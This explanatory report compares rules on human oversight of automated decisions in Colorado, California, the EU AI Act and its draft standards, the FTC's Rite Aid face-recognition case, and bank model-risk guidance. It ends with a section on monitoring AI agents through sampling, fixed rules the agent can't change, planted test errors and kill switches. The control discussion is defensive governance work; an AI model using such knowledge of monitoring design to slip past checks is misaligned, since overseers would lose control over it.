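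The court made that order 17 days before the governor signed the new act. According to the National Law Review, many of xAI's claims are moot because the new act dropped the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the lawsuit. Firms would therefore be unwise to count on a long delay, and the new act's duties still begin on 1 January.

### California's definition of human involvement

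California's rules on automated decisions under its privacy law begin on the same day as Colorado's act. They cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to Zweifel-Keegan, human involvement means that a person must understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the power to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

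CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, urged Colorado to move closer to California's test, calling Colorado's threshold significantly lower. A business in California can keep a tool outside the rules by involving a competent person, even if the tool's score strongly affects that person's view. The test's three parts don't mention time, although someone with five seconds could analyse little.

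The hiring manager from Colorado's example would fare differently in the three places:

| What the manager does | New York City | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews work samples, interviews everyone and sees the scores | Outside the law if another criterion counts at least as much as the score | Covered, unless the employer has evidence of the review | Outside the rules if the manager understands the score, analyses it with the other information and has authority to decide |
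| Hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else | Covered | Covered | Covered, if the business is large enough |

California's rules apply only to businesses that meet one of three thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million or handling the personal data of 100,000 consumers or households. Where they apply, they can give people more choice than Colorado's, because a business generally has to let people either opt out of the automated process beforehand or appeal afterwards to a person who can overturn the decision. This requirement doesn't cover a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A rejected applicant in California may therefore have no right to human review in a case where an applicant in Colorado would.

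A separate California bill, SB 947, concerns existing employees. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2026, after the governor vetoed a broader bill in 2025. As introduced, it would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and would call for a person to investigate independently when an employer used the system's output.

This approach requires human involvement, whereas the privacy rules let a business do without it if the business accepts the obligations that follow. A manager must also do more to investigate independently than to analyse a score. In the ICO's clocking-in example, a manager could satisfy California's privacy rules by understanding the report, checking it against the rota and having the power to ignore it. For an independent investigation, the manager would probably also have to talk to the employee and test the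 clock.

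## The EU AI Act's oversight duty and its technical standards

The rules in Britain, Colorado and California depend heavily on how much a person contributed to a decision, but the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, starts with the software's purpose. It classes systems for hiring, credit scoring and certain other sensitive uses as "high-risk". The companies that build and use these systems must arrange human oversight even if a person makes the final decision.

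*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a summary of draft European Commission guidelines by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that human oversight doesn't change a system's purpose or area of use. Adding a recruiter therefore doesn't take a hiring tool outside the Act. Some systems can qualify for an exemption, but not if they profile people, as tools that score applicants normally do.

The Act also leaves the GDPR in place. An employer could buy a hiring tool that complies with the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR by letting the tool reject people without meaningful human involvement.

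### One hiring tool and three duties

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain buys it to fill warehouse jobs. The software company is the developer, which the Act calls the "provider", and the supermarket is the deployer.

The developer's main oversight duty comes before the sale. It must design the tool so that people can effectively oversee it in use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the tool must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

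- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The developer might show recruiters which answers lowered a score, warn them that the tool handles foreign qualifications poorly, and let them invite a low-scoring applicant to interview with one click. Stopping the tool safely is harder because, if the supermarket halts it midway through a hiring round, some applicants will have scores and others won't. The developer could provide a way to return everyone to an unranked list.

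The developer can build some safeguards into the software and identify others for the supermarket to carry out, such as having a second recruiter read some of the rejected applications.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the supermarket to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time to read applications, but the article doesn't define it. The supermarket must also monitor the tool, keep its automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the tool and inform the developer and the regulator.

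A bank has a slightly easier task, because it meets the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

Some employers may not know which AI tools they use. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner describes asking people to name every AI system their company uses. They list three or four obvious ones, and then the human resources team mentions a screening tool it is trying out. The practitioner also finds gaps in firms' records of human oversight.

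Article 72 requires the developer to keep collecting and analysing data on the tool's performance after the sale, for as long as the tool is in use. The developer must check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

This duty can reveal problems no single employer could see. Suppose 20 people with foreign diplomas apply to the supermarket in a year, and six of them, or 30%, score high enough for an interview, compared with 45% of other applicants. With so few people, the tool's true pass rate for this group could easily be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. If 50 employers report the same figures, the developer has 1,000 such applicants and can narrow the range to 27% to 33%. The developer can then be confident that the gap is real and investigate whether the tool is misreading the diplomas.

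However, the developer can do this only if employers share their results. Under Article 72 they "may" provide data, and Article 26 requires them to inform the developer only "where relevant". A sensible developer would require regular reporting in its sales contracts.

### When an employer becomes the developer

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) warns that a company can take on the developer's duties by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, even if it wrote none of the software. If the supermarket's recruiters paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask it to rank them, the supermarket may have to meet Article 14 itself.

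The chatbot's original supplier must then give the supermarket documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless the supplier clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that ignores such a restriction could therefore have all of the developer's duties but very little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

### The new timetable

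These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Less than a month earlier, the EU adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delays Articles 14 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

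The postponement doesn't mention the chapter that contains Article 72, so a literal reader could argue that the article already applies. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have also been postponed, so it has little to apply to. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives December 2027 as the starting date for a neighbouring duty to report serious incidents involving Annex III systems, and the same date seems right for Article 72.

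Many tools will remain exempt after the starting date, because the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before then only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. If a software company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool to other employers for years, and the duties in Article 26 won't apply to those employers either. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline.

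The exemption means companies don't have to rebuild old products immediately. It also gives developers a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, including changes that would make a product easier to oversee.

The amendment also weakened a broader duty to train staff. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The change matters less for the supermarket's designated recruiters than for their colleagues, because Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained.

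### How a standard acquires legal effect

Article 14 doesn't specify how an override function should work or how to test whether recruiters can use it. Much of that detail will come from harmonised standards, which turn the law's requirements into technical specifications.

The Commission requests these standards, and recognised European standards organisations write them. The main organisations writing them for the AI Act are CEN and CENELEC, which set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including human oversight, according to The European Files. National standards bodies and other interested parties can comment on each draft during a public enquiry.

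Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, following the standard creates a "presumption of conformity". Regulators must then presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A developer may use another method but must itself show that it satisfies the law. Colorado's presumption instead works against the firm.

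The presumption is especially valuable to developers of hiring tools because they generally assess their own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, the system of outside assessors currently covers only biometric ones, such as facial recognition. The software company could therefore check its tool against the standard, declare it compliant and sell it without outside inspection.

### The drafts on human oversight

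The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in autumn 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market and doesn't focus on any one sector. The supermarket may therefore find it less useful than the software company does.

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body, shows how the draft fills in Article 14. It covers three kinds of oversight:

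- *Retrospective review* looks back at what the system has done. A recruiter might reread a sample of last week's rejections.
- *Alert-triggered intervention* brings in a person when the system signals a problem, such as a CV it can't read.
- *Continuous monitoring* keeps a person watching while the system runs.

The draft has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. For the hiring tool, these could mean ignoring a score, replacing a rejection with an invitation, and withdrawing a rejection already sent. Other clauses deal with reaction times, overloaded overseers and cases where nobody can intervene in real time. It also covers both awareness of automation bias and testing for it.

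| Document | Subject | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Developers' quality management | In force since 14 October |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Reached public enquiry on 28 May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | In development |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | German public enquiry closed on 7 October |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | International guidance on human oversight | German public enquiry closed on 16 February; still a draft in late May |

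The logging standard matters to oversight because a recruiter can't review a decision that wasn't recorded. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* gives February 2025 as the due date for its public enquiry, but the enquiry missed that date by more than 15 months.

The quality management standard took about 11 months from the planned start of its enquiry to coming into force, according to dates in CEN and CENELEC (2025) and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the oversight standard takes as long, it will come into force around July 2027, which would leave developers about five months to adapt their products before the duty begins.

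The international document, ISO/IEC 42105, has been in preparation since August 2023. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists the draft as guidance. The guidance could help a company use the same approach in several countries, but following it wouldn't create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

Companies seem to want more standards. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 industry professionals in Ireland and the UK, and 11 of them complained of a lack of standards specific to AI. Ten said they had to rely on blind faith that other companies were complying. An employer that buys a hiring tool is in much the same position. The researchers found participants through their own professional contacts, so these numbers may not represent industry as a whole.

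### Guidelines from the Commission

On 19 May 2026, more than three months after the original deadline, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, but don't explain how to oversee it. Bollard, King and colleagues note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) that guidance on compliance will follow.

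Under the amended Act, that later guidance must cover both Article 14 and Article 26, so the Commission could use it to explain what competence and support mean for the supermarket's recruiters. The Commission must also publish guidance and a voluntary template for developers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to hiring tools.

### Criticisms of the oversight duty

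Critics often complain that the duty is too vague. McClune (2026) objects in *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says exactly how companies should provide a competent overseer, or who that person is. Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but doesn't define the word.

Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to do this. A person can take over when the AI fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. A recruiter who can switch off a broken hiring tool achieves the first, but may catch none of its ordinary mistakes. A developer can't tell from Article 14 how much more than this its tool must enable a person to do.

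Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a law that covers so many uses. Even *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts this. If every review had to last ten minutes, reviewers would waste time on an applicant who lacks a required driving licence, and might have too little time for a complicated mortgage application. Standards and guidelines can be more specific than the law, but they will only help if they are ready in time.

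Another criticism is that developers can't control the deployer's staffing. The software company may build an excellent override function, but the supermarket may give one recruiter two days to read 2,000 applications, which allows about 29 seconds for each if the recruiter works eight hours a day.

Article 26 partly resolves this by making the supermarket responsible for its own staff and requiring it to follow the developer's instructions, which could specify a maximum workload. But the article also leaves the supermarket, as deployer, free to organise its own resources when it carries out the developer's oversight measures. The better reading is that the supermarket can choose how to carry out those measures but can't make them meaningless by providing too few people. A regulator or court may have to settle the point.

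A developer may prefer a vague instruction to provide "sufficient staff", because a strict workload limit could drive customers to a competitor. It could also write demanding instructions that it knows employers will ignore, then blame the employers when something goes wrong. The draft standard's clauses on overload and on the conditions for measures that deployers carry out could limit both tactics if the final text includes clear requirements.

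The criticism about automation bias has the best evidence behind it. A tool could meet Article 14's wording on automation bias by reminding recruiters not to trust it too much. But in the JRC experiment, a warning didn't stop discriminatory advice from affecting whom participants chose. According to the forum essay, people also tend to trust a more accurate system more, which makes them less likely to notice when it fails.

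Article 14 requires more than awareness. Recruiters must also be able to understand the tool and reject its output, and the overall requirement is that they can oversee it effectively. The draft standard's clause on testing is more promising than a warning, because a test can show that the warning didn't work. But the developer will probably test its tool on people who have time to concentrate, so the supermarket should repeat the test with its own recruiters at their normal workload.

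### Should standards bodies write guidance on fundamental rights?

Standards bodies can bring together engineers and other specialists. The standards they write can also have legal effect, unlike ordinary guidance, which gives developers a strong reason to follow them.

Technical standards are less suited to setting how much harm is acceptable. A standard for toasters can set a maximum surface temperature, based largely on evidence about burns. The draft oversight standard has a clause on limiting the risk that remains after deployers take their measures. For a hiring tool, that risk includes wrongly rejecting people, perhaps more often in some groups than others. Engineers can measure the difference between groups, but how much of it to tolerate is a political and legal judgement.

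Industry may also have too much influence on that judgement. JTC 21 has worked for more than five years, and a large software company can spare an employee for its meetings more easily than a trade union or an equality group can. Companies bring useful experience, but they also benefit from requirements that are cheap to meet. According to a European Ombudsman document, a complainant preparing a report on AI standardisation asked the Commission in January 2025 about the range of experts on the committee and the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC.

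Access to the texts is another problem, because DIN sells the draft oversight standard from €105.20 and the draft international guide costs at least another €74.40. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) discusses "unjustifiable costs" together with a case that the American campaigner Carl Malamud's organisation helped bring. In that case, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that harmonised standards on toy safety form part of EU law and that the public interest required access to them. The same reasoning should help people read finished AI standards, but it may not cover drafts, which people need to see if they want to change the text.

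Besides the price, another obstacle is that few rejected job applicants are likely to know about the web page where the British standards body, BSI, lets people read the draft and comment on it. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* showed only four comments.

Attempts to reduce the delays may make participation less useful. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced that they could skip the formal vote on an AI standard after a positive public enquiry and deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. If they do this with the oversight standard, they could publish it with a serious flaw that an equality group had already pointed out. Developers could rely on that version for legal protection once the Commission had listed it in the Official Journal.

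It would be better to divide the work. Standards bodies could specify how override functions, logs and tests for automation bias should work. The Commission could consult equality and data protection authorities on what those tests must show before an employer may use a tool, and include the answers in its guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which anyone could read for free.

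## Monitoring after deployment at Rite Aid and in banks

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will eventually require developers of hiring and credit tools to keep measuring how those tools perform after they are sold. Banks have monitored their credit models this way for many years, following detailed guidance from their regulators. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid put face recognition into hundreds of stores but, according to the US government, never found out how often it was wrong.

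### How an alert reached Rite Aid's staff

Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company in December 2023. Supermarket News reported that Rite Aid fundamentally disagreed with the allegations about face recognition and said they concerned a pilot programme. The company settled without admitting or denying them, so no court has tested the FTC's account.

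In its complaint, the FTC (2023) says Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, often from blurry security footage or photographs employees took on their phones. Cameras captured the faces of people entering a store, and software compared them with the watchlist. The software gave each possible match a confidence score and sent an alert to employees' work phones if the score passed a threshold. The alert showed both pictures and an instruction, most commonly "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

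Rite Aid told employees to act only if they believed the match was right, so its policy required a human to check every alert. But the alerts generally left out the confidence score, and the training never covered how to compare two faces. Employees were also supposed to call out the suspect's name before asking anyone to leave, although most watchlist entries had no name. They sometimes went further than the instructions in an alert. When the instruction was to observe a customer or offer help, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than they recorded observing.

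In one case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another, they called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched with a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Anyone who saw both pictures should have caught that mistake, which suggests that some employees barely looked.

The errors probably affected some racial groups more than others. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they weren't. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also significantly more likely to have low confidence scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. Rite Aid never checked whether accuracy differed by race or sex. An internal presentation in favor of expanding the system listed "media attention and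 customer acceptance" as the only risk.

### What Rite Aid didn't measure

In its contract, Rite Aid's first supplier disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid didn't ask either supplier for test results, and it didn't measure false matches during its pilot.

The second supplier's software at least let employees record the result of an alert, including by marking it a "Bad Match". Company policy required a result for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 employees recorded none for about two-thirds of them. Suppose employees receive 3,000 alerts, record results for 1,000 and mark 300 of those as bad. The error rate among recorded alerts is 30%, but the overall rate could be anywhere from 10%, if all the unrecorded alerts were correct, to about 77%, if all of them were wrong. The company can't assume that the unrecorded alerts resemble the recorded ones,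 because employees may not want to record that they threw out an innocent customer.

Some of the errors could be detected from the times and places of alerts, without help from employees. Over five days, one picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Employees in the Bronx added another picture in May 2020, and by July it had produced more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. A computer could have checked for such patterns every night and suspended the pictures. The FTC counted more than 2,000 alerts that followed a distant alert for the same person too quickly for one person to have plausibly caused both.

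### The duties in the Rite Aid order

A federal judge signed the settlement in February 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years. After that, or if it used another biometric system to watch customers in the meantime, the company would have to run a monitoring programme. Among other things, it would have to:

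- test the system before use and at least once a year, in conditions like those in its stores, and measure differences by race, sex, age and disability
- record whether each output was wrong and what employees did because of it
- review the watchlist at least monthly and remove any picture linked to two or more wrong outputs
- train the people who operate the system every year, including on automation bias, and stop anyone who increases the risk to customers from using it
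- report to the board at least once a year

The rule about two wrong outputs is the most useful of these because it sets a specific threshold and a required response. The Bronx picture would have triggered it early, since employees rarely recorded a result for its alerts but marked them as bad whenever they did. But a monthly review would still be slow for a picture that can produce 900 alerts in five days.

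Rite Aid would also have to tell people when it took harmful action against them because of an alert, except where safety or the nature of the incident prevented this. It had previously instructed employees not to reveal the system to customers. The company would have seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to answer in writing. It would have to establish whether the output was wrong and whether employees had responded properly. Checking only the software would miss cases in which an employee treated a customer badly after a correct match.

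The order requires Rite Aid to switch the system off if the company lacks sound scientific evidence that the outputs are likely to be accurate, or if it has reason to believe that wrong outputs could seriously harm customers and hasn't promptly removed the risk. Rite Aid therefore can't keep the system running just because nobody has proved that it fails. But the order sets no minimum accuracy, and a company might argue that a system with six correct alerts in ten is "likely" to be right.

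Bedoya (2023), in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya On FTC v. Rite Aid Corporation*, called the order a "baseline" for other companies and said that future offenders should expect an independent assessor. The order requires Rite Aid to hire outside assessors to check its data security every two years but lets it assess its own biometric systems, a gap that independent assessment would fill. Bedoya also argued that some technologies should never be deployed, an objection that monitoring would not address.

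Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, before the ban expired, so the rules for face recognition were never tested in practice there.

### How American banks check their models

A bank's model can also go wrong unnoticed and may cost the bank a great deal of money. *Model risk management* is the work of finding and limiting the damage from models that are wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the best-known guidance on it, SR 11-7, in April 2011. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

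SR 11-7 called for models to be validated by people who hadn't built them and had no stake in their approval. These reviewers were to examine whether a model's design made sense, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with what later happened. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the right incentives, enough competence and enough influence to get changes made.

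Suppose an analyst at the lender in the running example notices that the developer trained the scoring model entirely on loans from years of low interest rates. Her objection is effective challenge if she can delay the launch until someone tests the model on harder years, rather than only write a memo, and if her bonus doesn't depend on launching by June. The three conditions resemble those that Sterz and colleagues set for a person who checks individual decisions, but here they apply to someone who checks the model.

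SR 11-7 also told banks to track how overridden decisions turned out. It warned that if overrides were frequent, or consistently improved on the model, the model probably needed changing. For example, if a lender's officers keep correctly approving self-employed applicants against the score, the lender should fix the score.

### The 2026 revision

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, effective challenge, monitoring and the comparison of predictions with outcomes. It also tells banks to keep validating models they buy, even if the supplier won't reveal the code or data. But it is less strict than SR 11-7 in several ways.

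The guidance now states that a bank won't face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, so it does not oblige American banks to monitor their models. SR 11-7 was formally guidance too, but banks widely treated it as a requirement. A footnote adds that supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to "unsafe or unsound practices".

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They left out generative AI and AI agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to rely on their general risk management for these. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models, including an appendix on legal compliance.

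For people who apply for loans, the definition of model risk may matter more than any of these changes. The Federal Reserve defines it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from models. An applicant who is wrongly refused a loan may lose a house, while the lender loses only a little interest. A bank could therefore follow the guidance carefully and still give this kind of error very little attention, unless anti-discrimination or consumer law gives it another reason to. The methods are still worth copying, but a firm also has to measure the harm to applicants.

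### What Britain, Singapore and Canada add

Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, set out its expectations in a 2023 statement, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Its most useful addition is that a named senior manager should answer for model risk across the bank. It also expects banks to limit or adjust a model that performs badly, instead of just recording the problem. The statement is aimed at banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, so it would not directly cover a small lender.

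The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all kinds of financial institution and, unlike the new American guidance, would include generative AI and AI agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI systems and rate each one by its impact, complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Rating reliance is helpful because the same score is much riskier at a lender that follows it automatically than at one where officers read the file.

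Canada's guideline E-23 takes effect in May 2027 and applies to insurers as well as banks. It covers models, explicitly including AI, from design to retirement. Retirement needs oversight because another department can keep using a discontinued score in its spreadsheet when nobody checks it any more.

### A monitoring plan for a lender

None of these documents specifies exactly what a lender should count. The table gives one possible plan. Its thresholds are illustrations, and a real lender would have to choose its own.

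| What the lender measures | Owner | Threshold | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: applications with a missing or impossible income | Data manager | Over 2% in a day | Hold the affected decisions and repair the data |
| Outputs: shift in the spread of scores | Model analyst | Stability index above 0.1 | Explain the shift within two weeks; above 0.25, the credit director decides whether to keep using the model |
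| Outcomes: defaults compared with predictions, by score band | Credit risk manager | A gap that chance would rarely produce | Recalibrate the model or change the cut-off |
| Group differences: approvals by sex, age or ethnicity, where the law allows | Compliance officer | One group's approval rate below 80% of another's | Find the cause and re-examine a sample of refusals |
| Overrides: how often officers depart from the score, and how those cases turn out | Head of lending | Rate doubles or halves in a quarter | Audit a sample of overrides and confirmations |
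| Complaints: errors that reviews confirm | Complaints manager | Three with the same cause in a month | Find and correct everyone else affected |

The 80% figure comes from an old rule of thumb in American employment guidance. A ratio below it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination, and a smaller gap can still be unlawful.

The lender should set its thresholds before it sees the results. Otherwise it will be tempted to decide that each bad result isn't bad enough to act on. Each owner also needs the authority to carry out the action, or direct access to someone who has it. At Rite Aid, employees complained about false alerts from distant stores, but no level of complaints required anyone to act.

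Stricter thresholds aren't always better, because they cause more false alarms. If each of the six measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, and the alarms are independent, the lender will have at least one false alarm in about 26% of months. If false alarms are too frequent, people will start to ignore the alarms. A lender can reduce the problem by using an early threshold that only triggers a closer look and a higher one that requires a decision.

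Some measures also reveal problems much sooner than others. A broken data feed shows up within a day, but a default may take a year, and until then the lender has to rely on weaker signs, such as missed first payments. Problems are also harder to detect when there are fewer loans. If the model predicts that 5% of borrowers in a band will default, and 45 out of 500 do so instead of the expected 25, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If five out of 50 default instead of two or three, chance could easily explain the difference.

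### The population stability index

Lenders often use the *population stability index* to measure whether scores have shifted. It compares the share of applicants in each score band when the lender approved the model with the share now. If *e* is the expected share in a band and *a* is the actual share, the index is

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the bands and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half of the lender's applicants used to score below 650, but this month only 30% do.

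| Score band | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 650 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| 650 to 799 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 and above | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.241 |

By convention, lenders treat an index value below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a shift to investigate, and anything higher as a major shift. The value here is about 0.24, so the lender would look for a cause. It may have advertised to richer customers, or a software update may have started recording annual incomes as monthly ones. The software error would give many people loans they can't afford. They would be unlikely to complain about being approved, so the lender could detect the error from the index months before they began to default.

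The cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.25 are only conventions, and the index depends on how the lender draws its bands. If the lender merged the two lower bands in the example, the index for the same applicants would be about 0.20. The index can also rise by chance, especially when there are few applicants. With ten bands, it would average about 0.09 for 100 applicants a month and about 0.001 for 10,000, even if nothing had changed.

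A low value can be more misleading than a high one. The index doesn't measure outcomes, so it would stay at zero during the kind of drift described earlier, when borrowers default more often but their scores don't change. It would also stay at zero if scores fell for women and rose for men by amounts that cancelled out in every band. The lender can catch the second problem by calculating the index separately for each group, but it needs repayment data to catch the first.

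Repayment data still leaves out the people the lender refused. The lender could use approved borrowers with similar records to estimate how those people would have repaid, but the estimate assumes that the two groups behave alike, which is what the lender needs to check. Credit agencies may be able to provide better evidence by showing how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. But this evidence covers only those who found another loan, perhaps at a higher interest rate that made default more likely.

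Approving a random sample of applicants below the cut-off, as suggested earlier, shows most clearly whether such people would repay, but the lender may lose money. If it approves 100 of them a month for loans of £5,000 and 20 default, it loses up to £100,000. It can reduce the loss by offering smaller loans or by sampling only people just below the cut-off, though the narrower sample tells it less about people further below. A responsible lender should also limit how many of these loans it makes, because a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower too.

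### Why financial officials doubted the human in the loop

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned whether having a human in the loop was a good way to control AI. They suggested it mattered more for a firm to keep overall accountability (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

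Firms had expressed similar doubts to the Bank of England (2026) at roundtables on AI. Several participants said that their usual way of validating models, which relies on understanding how inputs lead to outputs, couldn't continue unchanged as generative AI and agents spread. Agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, also challenged the idea of a human in the loop.

In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said of AI agents that relying on a human for every action was "unlikely to be realistic", and that firms might need more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, which reports her remarks, also cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms already used AI agents.

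The practical argument is hard to dispute, because an agent can act faster than anyone can read. Accountability for the whole system also puts responsibility on someone who can change it, such as a senior manager who can hire more reviewers or withdraw an agent. A junior employee who clicks "approve" usually can't do either.

But Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, was speaking about financial stability, where the worry is that many automated systems could act at once and disrupt markets. An accountable director can't replace an officer who can listen to a refused loan applicant and reopen her file. Accountability also means little if the director receives no measurements, so it makes monitoring more necessary.

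In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked for comments on 12 proposed "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

### Monitoring agents that act thousands of times a day

Suppose a bank uses AI agents to handle 100,000 disputed card payments a day. An agent reads the customer's message, checks the transaction, and refunds the money or refuses. If a person spent one minute reviewing each case, the bank would need about 208 people working eight-hour days, which would remove most of the reason for using agents.

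The bank could instead have people check 400 random cases a day. At five minutes each, this takes about 33 hours, or a day's work for about four people. If they find eight mistakes, the agents' true error rate is probably between about 1% and 4%, or 1,000 to 4,000 mistakes a day. That is precise enough to show whether the agents are getting worse, especially after a few days of results.

Random samples are poor at finding rare, serious errors, though. If one case in 10,000 involves such an error, such as sending money to a stranger's account, a system that handles 100,000 cases a day will make about ten a day. A sample of 400 cases has only about a 4% chance of including any of them.

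A bank that uses an AI agent needs automated checks on every action the agent takes. Software can block a refund above £500, confirm that the account belongs to the customer, and stop an agent that suddenly refuses twice as many people as usual. The simplest checks should be fixed rules that the agent can't change. The bank can also use a second AI model to look for subtler mistakes, but a model similar to the agent may miss the same ones.

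Anything the checks flag can go to a person. If the checks catch nine of the ten serious errors and wrongly flag 1% of the other cases, reviewers will have about 1,009 cases a day to examine. At three minutes each, that is roughly 50 hours of work a day, which would take six people. But fewer than 1% of the flagged cases will be serious errors, so reviewers may start clearing everything. Planting known errors among the flagged cases would show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

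The bank then has to decide how many cases to send to human reviewers. Chatrath and colleagues propose choosing the cheapest review rule that reaches a target reliability on one set of cases, then fixing the rule and testing it on cases not used to choose it. Otherwise, a rule could look good only because it happened to suit the first set. The bank should also limit how severe errors can be, because 99% reliability is of little use if the errors in the other 1% of cases are catastrophic.

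Chatrath and colleagues distinguish checking an agent's finished work from stepping in partway through. For finished work, the bank can try out different review rules on saved records. If a person corrects an agent halfway, everything the agent does afterwards may change, so the bank has to run or simulate the process again. A rule that worked before may not work once the supplier has updated the agent, so the bank should repeat the test after every significant update.

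If the agents refused loans rather than refunds, the ICO's draft position on spot checks would apply, so a British bank that checked only a sample of decisions would still have to offer human review.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the agents. In July the Bank of England was exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). In September its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*.

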